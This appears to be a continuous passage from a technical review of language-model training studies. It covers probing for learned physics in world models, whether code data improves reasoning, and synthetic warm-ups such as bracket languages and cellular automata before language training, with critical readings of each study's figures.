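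This fits the training task, which rewards a model only for predicting the next move. It is also consistent with the earlier edits to Othello-GPT's internal board, because a model can use a board to choose moves without relying on it when learning arbitrary new labels. The disc-majority results show that pre-training on moves transferred very well to a natural question about the board. Pre-training can therefore have a large practical benefit even when the probe score is low.

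### What the 2026 reply changed

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed three design choices for the missing forces.

One problem was that the original model divided space into 7,000 bins. Each bin starts as a random list of numbers, so the network initially has no information about which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the original model's numbers recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. Points on a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clusters. Gravitational force depends on distance, which a model cannot measure accurately with such a poor map of space.

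Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, which Vafa and colleagues had tried and found less accurate. They were less accurate because small errors built up as the model made new predictions from its earlier ones, and the predicted orbit sometimes ran into the sun. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to correct small errors. Continuous coordinates then gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tested.

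Forces still did not appear clearly until the researchers also reduced how much of the past the model could use. They used linear probes to look for forces and for the ellipse's parameters, such as its length and width. The table gives approximate R² values.

| Positions the model can see | Force | Parameters of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

A model given 100 positions apparently fits an ellipse to the path and continues it, as Kepler would have done, while one given only two represents the Newtonian force. The 100-position model was also more accurate at predicting future positions, the task both had trained on.

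### Whether the designer supplied the physics

Limiting the view to two positions supplies a good deal of Newton's answer. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration caused by gravity. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, which a network can compute with a weighted sum. All that remains for it to learn is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law has this form.

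Their simulations also gave every star the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. If the masses had varied, as they did in the original experiment, two positions would not have been enough to work out the acceleration. They did not repeat the fine-tuning test that the original model had failed.

The reply does support a more modest kind of spontaneous emergence, since the model with a long context represented the ellipses almost perfectly without anyone labelling them. Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that several world models can fit a single task equally well, much as people can predict the path of a thrown ball without solving equations. On this view, the original model did not represent forces because it did not need them for its task.

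The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* goes further and overstates the case, saying that without the added assumptions "it is impossible to learn" the right model. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiment without those assumptions and probed the model before fine-tuning it. A linear probe's force predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions. After full fine-tuning, the model's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05.

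Internò and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning erased what the model had learned. They found that it weakened the representation of speed and distance, and they attribute this to fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. This may explain the failure on our solar system, but Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned on systems with many different stars and still got wrong laws. The probe also shows only that information about force was present, not that the model would use it for a new task.

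Researchers disagree about whether that information is present at all. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained similar models on 100,000 orbits, using the same bins. Linear probes for acceleration on four of these models did hardly better than always predicting zero. The two results may be compatible, because these models had far less training data than the original, and Internò and colleagues found in simulated fluids that such probes work only when a model predicts well.

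Christou and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on 25 force values per orbit and scored how well the directions of the predicted forces matched the true ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no agreement on average. The plain model scored 0.34. The best of eight modified versions reached 0.54 by using positions relative to the star and an extra training objective that linked the model's descriptions of a planet at successive moments. Training on correct forces from the start gave only 0.28, so supplying the physics directly did not ensure that the model could use it later. The ranking is uncertain because each score comes from a single pre-training run.

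Liu suggests training on more varied motion instead of building in assumptions. A model that had to predict both planetary orbits and chaotic systems would benefit more from representing forces, because Newton's laws apply to both, while ellipses don't help predict chaotic systems.

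## Whether training on code improves reasoning in language

Most developers of large language models include computer code in the training data, even when they are not building a programming assistant. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of code in the pre-training data at 4.5 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 and 17 per cent for Llama 3. One reason developers include code is a widespread belief that it improves a model's reasoning in ordinary language.

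Controlled experiments have found gains on some tasks and losses on others. The results depend largely on whether the training data consists of bare programs or pages that mix programs with explanations.

### The conjecture about GPT-3.5

In December 2022 Yao Fu, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot published a blog post about GPT-3.5, the family of OpenAI models behind the first version of ChatGPT. They wanted to explain why these models could do chain-of-thought reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Instruction training did not seem to be the cause, because OpenAI had trained an earlier model, text-davinci-001, to follow instructions and it could not reason this way. They called training on code "the number one suspect", in a passage quoted in *Code*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects.

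The post cited other models as support. Google's PaLM had 5 per cent code in its training data and could do chain-of-thought reasoning. So could OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which came from a project that used 159 gigabytes of code, equal to about 28 per cent of GPT-3's original training data. In HELM, a large comparison of models, those trained on code also did well at reasoning in language, including one with only 12 billion parameters.

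These models differed in many ways besides training on code. *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, a summary of the post, adds that code-davinci-002 probably did not start from the original GPT-3. Fu and his co-authors wrote only that complex reasoning was "likely" to come from code, but Liang (2022) left out that qualification when announcing the post in *Last Week in AI #198* under the line "Language models learn to reason from code".

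Later comparisons of existing models gave mixed results. In work that Petty and colleagues review, Kim and colleagues found that models trained on code were better at entity tracking, which means keeping track of where objects are as they are moved around in a text. Coda-Forno and colleagues found no improvement on tests adapted from cognitive psychology.

### A small model with code and a larger one without

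In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model on about 100 gigabytes of mainly Chinese text and 50 gigabytes of Python. To test whether the code helped reasoning, they compared the model with two existing ones trained on text alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Text only, 2.6 billion | Text only, 13 billion | Text and code, 2.6 billion |
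|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| Chinese law exam | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| Science questions | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Questions about code | 47.0 | 46.9 | 50.5 |

The model with code beat a text model five times its size on three of the four language tests, but by at most 1.7 points. The larger text model was no better than the smaller one at law and slightly worse at science, so a small lead over it means little. Every logic score is a multiple of 1/22, which suggests that the test had 22 questions and the three models differed by one question each.

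The comparison was also uneven. Petty and colleagues point out that the code model trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text models on about 26.5 billion, so it had almost 60 per cent more data. It also had a different number of attention heads, slightly different optimiser settings and a larger vocabulary, with 130,044 tokens instead of 40,000. The larger vocabulary may have affected the scores, because Ma and colleagues took each model's answer to be the option that made the text most predictable, and predictability depends partly on how the tokeniser splits the text.

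Ma and colleagues concluded that code improved general reasoning with almost no negative transfer. But the score on DuReader, which tests extracting answers from a passage, fell from 15.3 to 8.7. Scores on two tests of judging whether one sentence implies another fell by 1.2 and 1.6 points.

They tested chain-of-thought reasoning by putting a worked explanation in the prompt. Both small models improved greatly, and the one trained with code stayed ahead by 1.5 points on science questions and 3.3 on analogies. This measured how well the models used an explanation they were given, while the 2022 post was about models that write their own.

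Ma and colleagues also added code when they fine-tuned the small text model to follow instructions. Compared with fine-tuning on text instructions alone, this raised the law score by 0.9 points and the logic score by one question, but lowered the science score by 1.0 point and the analogy score by 1.8. They concluded that code helps general reasoning more in pre-training than in fine-tuning.

### How much code, and when

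Aryabumi and colleagues trained 64 models and controlled the amount of data much more carefully. In one experiment, they trained six 470-million-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from zero to 100 per cent. They report relative changes, so a rise from 50 to 51.7 counts as 3.4 per cent. Their "natural language reasoning" score combines 11 benchmarks, including question answering, sentence completion and working out what a pronoun refers to.

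The reasoning score was highest when code made up 25 per cent of the training data, 3.4 per cent above the model trained without code. It did not fall much until code reached 75 per cent of the data, and then it dropped quickly. The model trained only on code scored 18.3 per cent lower than the one trained only on text. Factual knowledge declined as soon as code was added, by 3.4 per cent when code was a quarter of the data and by 31 per cent when it was three quarters.

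Code improved language reasoning more when it came first in training than when it was mixed evenly with text throughout. The researchers trained a model on 200 billion tokens of code, then on another 200 billion tokens that were 90 per cent text. It scored 8.8 per cent higher on language reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text. A model trained on equal amounts of code and text throughout scored 3.2 per cent higher than the text-only model. Models with 2.8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

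The model that started with code was trained on 180 billion tokens of text, less than half as much as the text-only model, and still did better on language tasks. This is good evidence of transfer, because training on less text should have made it worse at them. However, a fifth of the code in the first stage was markup such as HTML and Markdown, which contains a lot of ordinary language. The comparison also lacked a model trained on text in both stages, so part of the gain could come from the two-stage schedule.

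Aryabumi and colleagues then tested code in the cooldown, a short final stage of training in which developers give more weight to high-quality data. A cooldown with 20 per cent code raised language reasoning by 3.6 per cent and factual knowledge by 10.1 per cent. A cooldown without code did not change reasoning and raised factual knowledge by 3.1 per cent.

### Tasks that improved and tasks that got worse

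Petty and colleagues examined whether training on code improves compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. Programs provide plenty of practice because they reuse the same variables and functions in many combinations. The researchers fine-tuned their models to translate English into logical notation, so that "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes a formula with *eat* as the action, *hedgehog* as the agent and *cake* as the thing eaten. They then tested the models on sentences that used known words or phrases in new positions.

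Models trained on more code did better. On the harder cases in a simplified version of the notation, the best-fit line rose by 14.7 percentage points as code went from none of the training data to all of it, with the total amount of data fixed. When code was added to the language data instead of replacing some of it, the slope was 16.5 points. The improvement seems to come from putting the right words in the right roles rather than from writing tidier formulas, since models trained on more code were generally no better at balancing their parentheses.

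The benefit disappeared when the output was ordinary English. In another test, the models had to turn active sentences into passive ones, and accuracy fell as the share of code rose. Accuracy also fell on tests of word parts, implied meanings, general knowledge and reasoning about fantasy scenarios. These declines appeared even when code was added to the language data rather than replacing some of it, so the loss of language data cannot explain them.

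The researchers fitted a similar line for each non-programming task in BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tests. On the multiple-choice tasks, with the amount of data fixed, the average slope was not significantly different from what chance would produce. But the slopes varied significantly more than chance would produce (p = 0.0002), and the best quarter was significantly higher (p = 0.006), so code made these small models better at some tasks and worse at others.

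### Separating programs from explanations

Most of this work treated everything from a code repository as code. Zhao and colleagues made finer distinctions, dividing their corpus of ten trillion tokens into seven categories.

- Code consists of standalone programs and functions, mostly from the software-sharing site GitHub. The researchers removed comments and explanations, and kept only material with a high density of actual code.
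- Code-NL (for "natural language") mixes code with prose. It includes notebooks, question-and-answer pages and worked problems in mathematics, finance and science.
- The other five are web pages, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text.

In their fixed-budget experiment, they removed only the standalone programs. The models were mixtures of experts, which process each token with only a few of their many sub-networks. On average, the model trained with programs scored 14.38 per cent lower on mathematics than the one trained without them. The difference was small on school-level problems (+0.4 per cent on GSM8K and −3 per cent on CMath) but much larger on harder ones (−22.64 per cent on MATH, −47.16 per cent on OlympiadBench and −71.53 per cent on Minerva-Math). Scores on two tests of everyday reasoning were a little over 2 per cent lower.

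These are also relative changes, so they can look large when scores are low. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with two smaller mixtures of experts and two ordinary (dense) networks. Each cell gives the score with programs, then the score without them.

| Model | Mathematics overall | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 36.2 / 38.5 | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 |
| 16 experts | 31.6 / 32.9 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 |
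| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 45.1 / 46.6 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 20.1 / 25.1 | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 |

The overall drop is between 3 and 6 per cent in three of these models and 20 per cent in the smallest, although the individual scores published for the smallest model differ by only about 5 per cent on average. MATH500 scores were lower with programs in all four repetitions, but OlympiadBench scores, which had one of the largest drops in the main experiment, were higher in all four. The direction of the overall effect therefore seems fairly reliable, but 14.38 per cent is probably too high as a general estimate.

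The size of the corpus is also easy to misread, because each model almost certainly saw only a small part of its ten trillion tokens. According to the published settings, training ran for 24,000 steps with 2,048 sequences in each, so covering the whole corpus would have required sequences about 200,000 tokens long.

The model "without code" had still seen code in training. Its 5-billion-parameter version solved 25 per cent of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, presumably because it had learned from pages that mix code with explanation. The version also trained on standalone programs solved 48.8 per cent. The experiment therefore measures what standalone programs add to a corpus that already contains a lot of explained code.

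### The case for structured explanations

Earlier researchers often counted web markup and other mixed material as code. Zhao and colleagues think that these studies credited programs with a benefit that came from the text around them. When they removed the programs from their training data but kept the mixed pages, their models did better at mathematics.

Aryabumi and colleagues provide some independent support. They started with a model trained only on web code and replaced 15 per cent of its data with GitHub discussions, programming questions and answers, and notebooks. Language reasoning improved by 6.3 per cent, but programming got 9.4 per cent worse. Replacing 20 per cent with markup improved language reasoning by 2.8 per cent. Mixed material was therefore better for language than the ordinary code it replaced.

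To test their explanation, Zhao and colleagues looked for mathematical text with a clear step-by-step structure, which they call cognitive scaffolds. They trained a simple classifier to tell 200,000 samples of code from 200,000 samples of ordinary text, then ran it on their mathematics data. It picked out solutions laid out a bit like programs, with indented steps, subgoals and checks. One example breaks a divisibility problem into a setup, a key simplification, a reduced condition and a bound on the possible answers.

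The researchers replaced part of the mathematics data with these samples, keeping the total amount of mathematics the same. Average mathematics scores rose by 17.56 per cent. Scores on MATH rose by 23.17 per cent and on OlympiadBench by 47.78 per cent, but scores on GSM8K fell by 6.29 per cent. Programming scores fell by about 1 per cent.

This shows that the choice of mathematics data matters a great deal, but it is weak evidence about code. The scaffolds are mathematics, so the gain did not require transfer between subjects. They were also about five times as long as the texts in the MATH dataset and contained more steps. Either difference could explain the improvement, even if structure played no special role. A direct test of mixed text would remove the mixed pages and keep the programs. Zhao and colleagues never ran this test, so they inferred the value of mixed text from the effect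 of removing something else.

They also recorded which experts the models used. Removing programs changed the routing of code a lot and of mathematics somewhat, whereas removing scaffolds had smaller, more scattered effects. This fits their account, but a change in routing does not show that one kind of data helped with another.

### Corrupted code, pseudocode and flowcharts

Researchers can also test what matters in code by damaging it and seeing what a model still learns. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, running 3,331 fine-tuning experiments on models from five families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The main dataset contained 120,000 instructions with solutions in ten programming languages, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

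The researchers first tested whether code helped by comparing four options for each model: no fine-tuning, fine-tuning on code, on ordinary language, or on an equal mix of the two. One of the two options with code came first on 64 per cent of the language tasks and 86 per cent of the mathematics and code-comprehension tasks. If all four options were equally good, one of those two would come first half the time, so the evidence for language tasks is modest. The language dataset also covered different subjects from the code dataset, so differences between their results could reflect topic as well as format.

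The comparisons between versions of the same code are cleaner. Some edits changed the meaningful words, for example by renaming every variable or shuffling the comments. One version replaced the programming keywords with nonsense words, so that "if char not in vowels" became "garply i not in baz". Other edits changed the layout or form, by removing all spaces or rewriting the program as pseudocode (an informal outline), a flowchart, an invented programming language or a numbered list of steps in English.

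Nearly every edit lowered performance somewhat. Changes to structure did more harm than changes to meaning, especially in mathematics and programming. But pseudocode and flowcharts often matched or beat the original code on tasks other than writing programs, even though they used far fewer tokens. The numbered steps in English generally did worst, and because they count as a structural change, they may partly explain the poor average for structural changes.

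Code with misleading comments or unreadable names also remained competitive. Waheed and colleagues think models exploit regular patterns that survive the damage. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have taught the models little new reasoning. They had all seen large amounts of code in pre-training, and a model that already understands programs may lose little from fine-tuning on 120,000 damaged examples.

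The choice of programming language made little difference. Python was often best for language tasks, perhaps because it looks more like English. Java and Rust often did well for mathematics.

### The complexity of the programs

In *Not All Code Is Equal*, Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether training on more complicated programs improves reasoning more. They measured how complicated a program was by its length in logical lines and by its cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through it. A program with no branches has a cyclomatic complexity of 1, and each simple yes-or-no branch adds 1.

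The researchers built one collection from different solutions to the same problems and another from problems of varying difficulty. For each collection and each complexity measure, they made five datasets of increasing complexity and a control that mixed all the levels, each with 8,087 examples. They then fine-tuned six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on six reasoning benchmarks.

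Accuracy often peaked when the training code was moderately complex. Qwen models did best with a cyclomatic complexity of about 10 in both collections, while the accuracy of Llama models often fell as complexity rose. Mistral did best with very simple or very complex code. In some cases, fine-tuning on complex code left a model worse at reasoning than fine-tuning on ordinary conversations did.

The study reports that code from a limited range of complexity beat the mixed control in 20 of 24 experiments, or 83 per cent, which is exactly the rate expected from chance alone. An experiment counted as a success if any of the five limited-range datasets beat the control. If complexity made no difference, the control would come first among the six datasets one time in six, and at least one of the others would beat it in the remaining 83 per cent of experiments. The agreement between Qwen models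 is more interesting, but the best range of complexity seems to differ between model families, so a developer would have to find it by trial.

### Four possible mechanisms

Ma and colleagues suggested that programs teach models to track variables. A program may set a value in one line and use it many lines later, much as a long argument relies on an earlier fact. The advantage in entity tracking and the limited harm from renaming variables both fit this idea, since a model still has to track a variable that has been renamed var_4. However, none of the training experiments isolated this skill, and flowcharts worked well even though they leave out much of the detail about variables.

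There is better evidence that training on code helps models handle nested structure. It improved translation into logical formulas, where one phrase fits inside another, and damaging the structure of the code mattered more than damaging its words. But the skill carried over mainly to tasks that look somewhat like code. It did not help models rewrite English sentences, even though these also have nested phrases.

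Zhao and colleagues favour step-by-step explanation as the mechanism. The poor results from numbered English steps are not a direct test of this idea, because those lists described what a program does ("define a function", "check the input"), whereas a worked solution in a notebook explains why each step leads to the answer. The gains that Aryabumi and colleagues found from programming questions and notebooks are more relevant, although nobody separated the effect of the explanations from that of the extra prose.

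Code may also help because it is cleaner than the average web page. Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of ordinary code with Python problems whose solutions had passed formal verification. Language reasoning rose by 9 per cent, more than with any other material they mixed in. But quality cannot be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues filtered their programs strictly for syntax, duplication and density, yet their models did better at mathematics when trained without the programs. Waheed and colleagues found that fine-tuning on deliberately corrupted code did little harm.

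### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree about language tasks partly because they define code differently. Ma and colleagues used whole Python files, and Petty and colleagues left comments in their code and suspected that the comments might matter. Aryabumi and colleagues included markup in the first stage of their most successful experiment. Only Zhao and colleagues removed the explanations from the programs and studied the programs separately. The small losses they found on everyday reasoning may therefore be compatible with the gains others found from broader collections.

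The disagreement about mathematics probably has more to do with how each study budgeted its training data. Petty and colleagues replaced general web text, which contains little arithmetic, with code, and arithmetic improved. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, programs replaced some mathematics as well as other text, and mathematics got worse. Removing the mathematics data cut the scores of the four smaller models roughly in half, a far larger effect than programs had, so a model with slightly less of it should do worse even if programs teach something useful. The two studies also used different tests, multiplication in one and competition problems in the other. Ma and colleagues added code to the text without a matching increase for the text-only models, so the extra training could explain the gain they found.

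The training stage explains why code sometimes helps a lot and sometimes hardly at all. Aryabumi and colleagues got their largest gains in language reasoning by training on code first and text afterwards, while Petty and colleagues mixed the two throughout training. Waheed, Twist and their colleagues fine-tuned models that had already learned from code, so they could compare kinds of code but could not measure the effect of learning from code at all. The original conjecture was about models as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. None of these researchers trained two models of that size that differed only in their code data.

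## Training on brackets, cellular automata and music before language

Strings of brackets, cellular automata and piano music contain no words and no facts about the world, so if training on them helps a model learn language afterwards, the benefit cannot come from vocabulary or factual knowledge. This makes them a cleaner test of far transfer than code, which contains English words in its comments and variable names. Training on them usually does help, by a modest amount, but researchers disagree about why.

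### From piano music to Spanish

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, trained LSTM networks on 172 hours of classical piano, written as a sequence of symbols for notes, timing and volume. They then retrained only the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, on Spanish text and froze the rest of the network. Since only the embeddings could adapt to Spanish, any skill at relating one word to another had to come from the music.

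They measured the result as perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if 100 words were equally likely.

| First training data | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally common | 514 |
| Random words, as common as in real Spanish | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Pairs of matching symbols, nested | 171 |
| Pairs of matching symbols that can cross | 170 |
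| Java code without comments | 139 |
| Eleven other human languages | 61 to 118 |
| Spanish | 52 |

The music data had less than a quarter as many tokens as the random words, so the amount of training does not explain the gap. But random words set a low baseline, because a network trained on them learns that earlier words are useless for prediction, and freezing its weights keeps it from unlearning this. The experiment had no untrained network for comparison, so the size of the benefit from music is uncertain.

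Nested pairs of symbols helped no more than crossing pairs. This was the more surprising result, because an influential theory in linguistics holds that nesting one phrase inside another is the core of human language. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky concluded that the ability to look back for one related symbol may be just as useful to an LSTM as the ability to handle nesting.

In *Listen and Chant Before You Read*, Nomura (2026) trained Transformers on music, then poetry, then prose, updating all the weights throughout. This lowered perplexity by 17.5 per cent compared with training on prose alone, though the poetry was English and supplied part of that gain. In the largest model, a 5.5 per cent advantage remained when further training no longer helped. That model had only about 400,000 parameters, so the result is weak evidence about models of ordinary size.

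### How pre-pretraining works

Most later studies use a procedure that researchers call pre-pretraining, because it comes before ordinary pre-training.

1. A short program generates sequences according to a simple rule.
2. A model with random weights trains briefly on these sequences, often for only 500 updates.
3. The researchers keep the weights, but usually reset the embeddings and the output layer because the old symbols do not correspond to words.
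4. The model trains on ordinary text, with all its weights free to change.
5. The researchers compare it with an identical model that skipped the warm-up and, in better experiments, with one that warmed up on text.

k-Shuffle Dyck, a language of k kinds of brackets, is a popular source of sequences. Every opening bracket needs a closing one, but the pairs may cross. Here is a short string with three kinds of bracket, read one symbol at a time.

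| Symbol | Brackets now open | Closing brackets allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | ) |
| [ | ( and [ | ) or ] |
| ) | [ | ] |
| { | [ and { | ] or } |
| ] | { | } |
| } | none | none |

To predict which closing brackets can come next, a model must keep track of how many brackets of each kind are open. In the stricter language k-Dyck, pairs must nest, so only the most recently opened bracket can close. The third symbol in `([)]`, for example, is illegal in k-Dyck.

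A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change together at each step, according to a rule about their neighbours. Under a well-known rule called Rule 110, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both neighbours are all 1. Starting from a single 1, with zeros beyond the edges, the first five rows are:

```
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1
0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1
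0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1
0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1
```

To predict a cell, a model must find the same place in the previous row and read three cells there. If each sequence follows a different rule, the model must also work out the rule from the earlier rows.

### Savings in text

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters on sequences of 64 kinds of bracket before training them on language. Without this warm-up, the larger model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of web text. With a warm-up of about 30 million tokens, it reached the same loss (the training penalty for poor predictions) after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33 per cent fewer.

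Their controls, on the smaller model, show that the content of the warm-up matters. Random strings made the model worse than no warm-up at all. Imitations of the bracket data that copied only the frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples helped less than the bracket data itself. Training on brackets also helped more than the same number of updates on ordinary text, but extending the bracket warm-up past a certain point did harm.

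Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (*Procedural Pretraining*, 2026) compared many simple tasks, such as sorting a sequence or removing its duplicates. In tiny two-layer models, different tasks improved different skills. Training on nested brackets raised accuracy at finding one item in a list of 30 pairs from about 10 to 98 per cent, while Rule 110 helped most with a form of addition. They then trained larger models on real data, some after a warm-up on simple tasks with 0.1 to 0.3 per cent as many tokens as the main dataset. The models with the warm-up clearly beat those without it. The runs that needed the least data matched the loss of models without the warm-up using 55 per cent of the web text, 67 per cent of the code or 86 per cent of the mathematics. The improvements persisted in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and with up to 10.5 billion tokens.

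In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used a 12 by 12 grid of cells, each in one of ten states. A small neural network with random weights supplied a new rule for each sequence. They discarded sequences that a standard compression program could shrink to less than half their size, since these were too predictable.

After 164 million tokens of this data, models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters generally finished language training with 4 to 6 per cent lower perplexity and reached the usual perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast. Gains on reasoning tests were less consistent. The share of school mathematics problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent, and the improvement in programming was not statistically significant.

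Automata also worked better as a warm-up than ordinary text, even text with ten times as many tokens: perplexity was 5 per cent lower than after a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model starting on text first learns shallow patterns, such as which words often occur together. An automaton with an unfamiliar rule has no such shortcuts. The main training also includes plenty of text, so adding a little more helps less than adding something different.

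Other studies found that text was the better warm-up when little text followed. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) found that warming up on text gave a much larger advantage early in language training than warming up on brackets, but the best bracket model was ahead by the time training reached 300 million words. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained models on a deliberately small collection of English, Dutch and Chinese text, and found that extra English text beat music, artificial grammars and automata by a wide margin.

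*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that when only 100 million unique tokens of text were available, repeated passes over that text beat every synthetic warm-up tested. The benefits of synthetic data also shrank as the amount of text grew. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Lee and colleagues, whose largest model kept its advantage through 98 billion tokens.

### Larger models and longer training

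The most thorough test is by Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with 500 million, 1 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most runs used 21 billion tokens of ordinary data, and the longest used 100 billion. They trained each of the three smaller sizes on four mixtures of web text, code, mathematics and other material, making 12 combinations.

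The table shows the average change, in percentage points, across ten tests of reading, science, everyday reasoning and word prediction. The control model also trained for 500 updates, but on ordinary data.

| Model size | Bracket warm-up | Text control |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| 1 billion | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| 3 billion | +1.3 | +0.2 |

Training on brackets beat the control in 10 of the 12 combinations, so extra updates alone do not explain the gains. In the 100-billion-token runs, the 3-billion-parameter models ended 1.2 and 1.6 points ahead on the two mixtures tested. The 7-billion-parameter model, trained on up to 75.5 billion tokens, gained 0.6 points on average, and its lead was largest at the end of training, at 1.0 point.

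Yamaguchi and colleagues estimate that training on brackets first saved the 3-billion-parameter model at least 21 billion tokens. The warmed-up model scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the ordinary one scored 62.0 after 84 billion. Scores rise slowly at this stage, so a small difference in score corresponds to many tokens. However, they compared the models only about every 21 billion tokens, so the estimate rests on the warmed-up model scoring 0.3 points higher one checkpoint earlier. The warm-up itself used about a billion tokens.

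A mixture called OLMo3, which contains many academic papers, was the exception. Training on brackets first lowered the average score of models with 1 billion parameters by 0.5 points and made no difference at 3 billion. To test whether OLMo3's code and mathematics already teach whatever brackets teach, the researchers raised the share of mathematics in another mixture from 1.3 to 17 per cent, which also reduced its web text to the same share as in OLMo3. The gain from brackets stayed at about 2 points, and almost disappeared only when they removed all web text. The failure on OLMo3 remains unexplained.

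### Grammar or retrieval

Hu and colleagues attribute the benefit of training on brackets to a grammatical prior, a tendency to learn the structure of sentences. In "the dog that the cats chase barks", the subject of "barks" is "dog", but another clause separates them. A model has to make a similar link to match a closing bracket to an earlier opening one.

Bracket training, unlike warming up on text, improved scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one paired with it. After language training, the model worked better with only the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets than with a random half, though not as well as with all of them.

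Yamaguchi and colleagues found little sign of a grammatical benefit. BLiMP scores rose in 9 of their 12 combinations, but only one rise was stable by their definition, meaning that the average improvement over several checkpoints exceeded its standard deviation. With a 500-million-parameter model and the same web text that Hu and colleagues had used, scores fell by 0.6 points.

Results were more consistent on a retrieval test, in which the model reads a list of nouns and later has to predict the same list. Training on brackets first improved performance in all 12 combinations, and 7 of the improvements were stable. Several of the tests with the largest gains also depend on earlier text, such as one in which the model predicts the last word of a long passage.

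They then compared four synthetic warm-ups in the 3-billion-parameter model. Lower loss means better retrieval.

| Warm-up | Ten-test average | BLiMP | Retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Brackets with markers that identify each pair | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Removing duplicates from a list | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

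Training on cellular automata helped about as much as training on brackets, even though automata have no nested structure. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that useful warm-up tasks teach a model to retrieve something from a specific earlier position. Removing duplicates doesn't help, they argue, because the model only needs to track which items it has seen.

That explanation of the failure is doubtful. To write out the remaining items in order, a model has to go back to the list and copy them. Jiang and colleagues found the same task among the most useful. Transferring only the attention layers from a small model trained on it raised accuracy at finding an item in a list from 11 to 89 per cent, so the task evidently can teach retrieval. Transferring every layer raised accuracy to only 19 per cent. Their warm-ups on real data were far shorter, at a few million tokens instead of about a billion.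 The large loss may therefore come from overtraining or from parts of the network other than the attention layers.

Hu and colleagues also tested a language in which every string repeats itself, such as 123123. Predicting the second half requires only retrieving the first, but this warm-up did not help at any length. Retrieval fits the evidence better than grammar does, but not every form of retrieval practice helps.

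### Logic, stacks and proteins

A richer warm-up may produce benefits that are barely visible in perplexity. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a 254-million-parameter model to write the next step of logical proofs. For instance, given "if P then Q" and "P", the next step is "Q". They renamed the symbols at random so the model could not rely on particular letters. They then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of text.

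The model warmed up on logic reached 80 per cent accuracy on 17 simple language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens than one without a warm-up. Its final accuracy was 87.4 per cent, compared with 80.3 per cent with a brackets warm-up and 77.3 per cent with none. Its perplexity was the same as after brackets and only 1 per cent lower than with no warm-up, and BLiMP scores were similar across the models. The choice of tasks favoured the warmed-up models, because the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one of those models reached 80 per cent. This matters less when comparing logic with brackets. The study had no text warm-up as a control.

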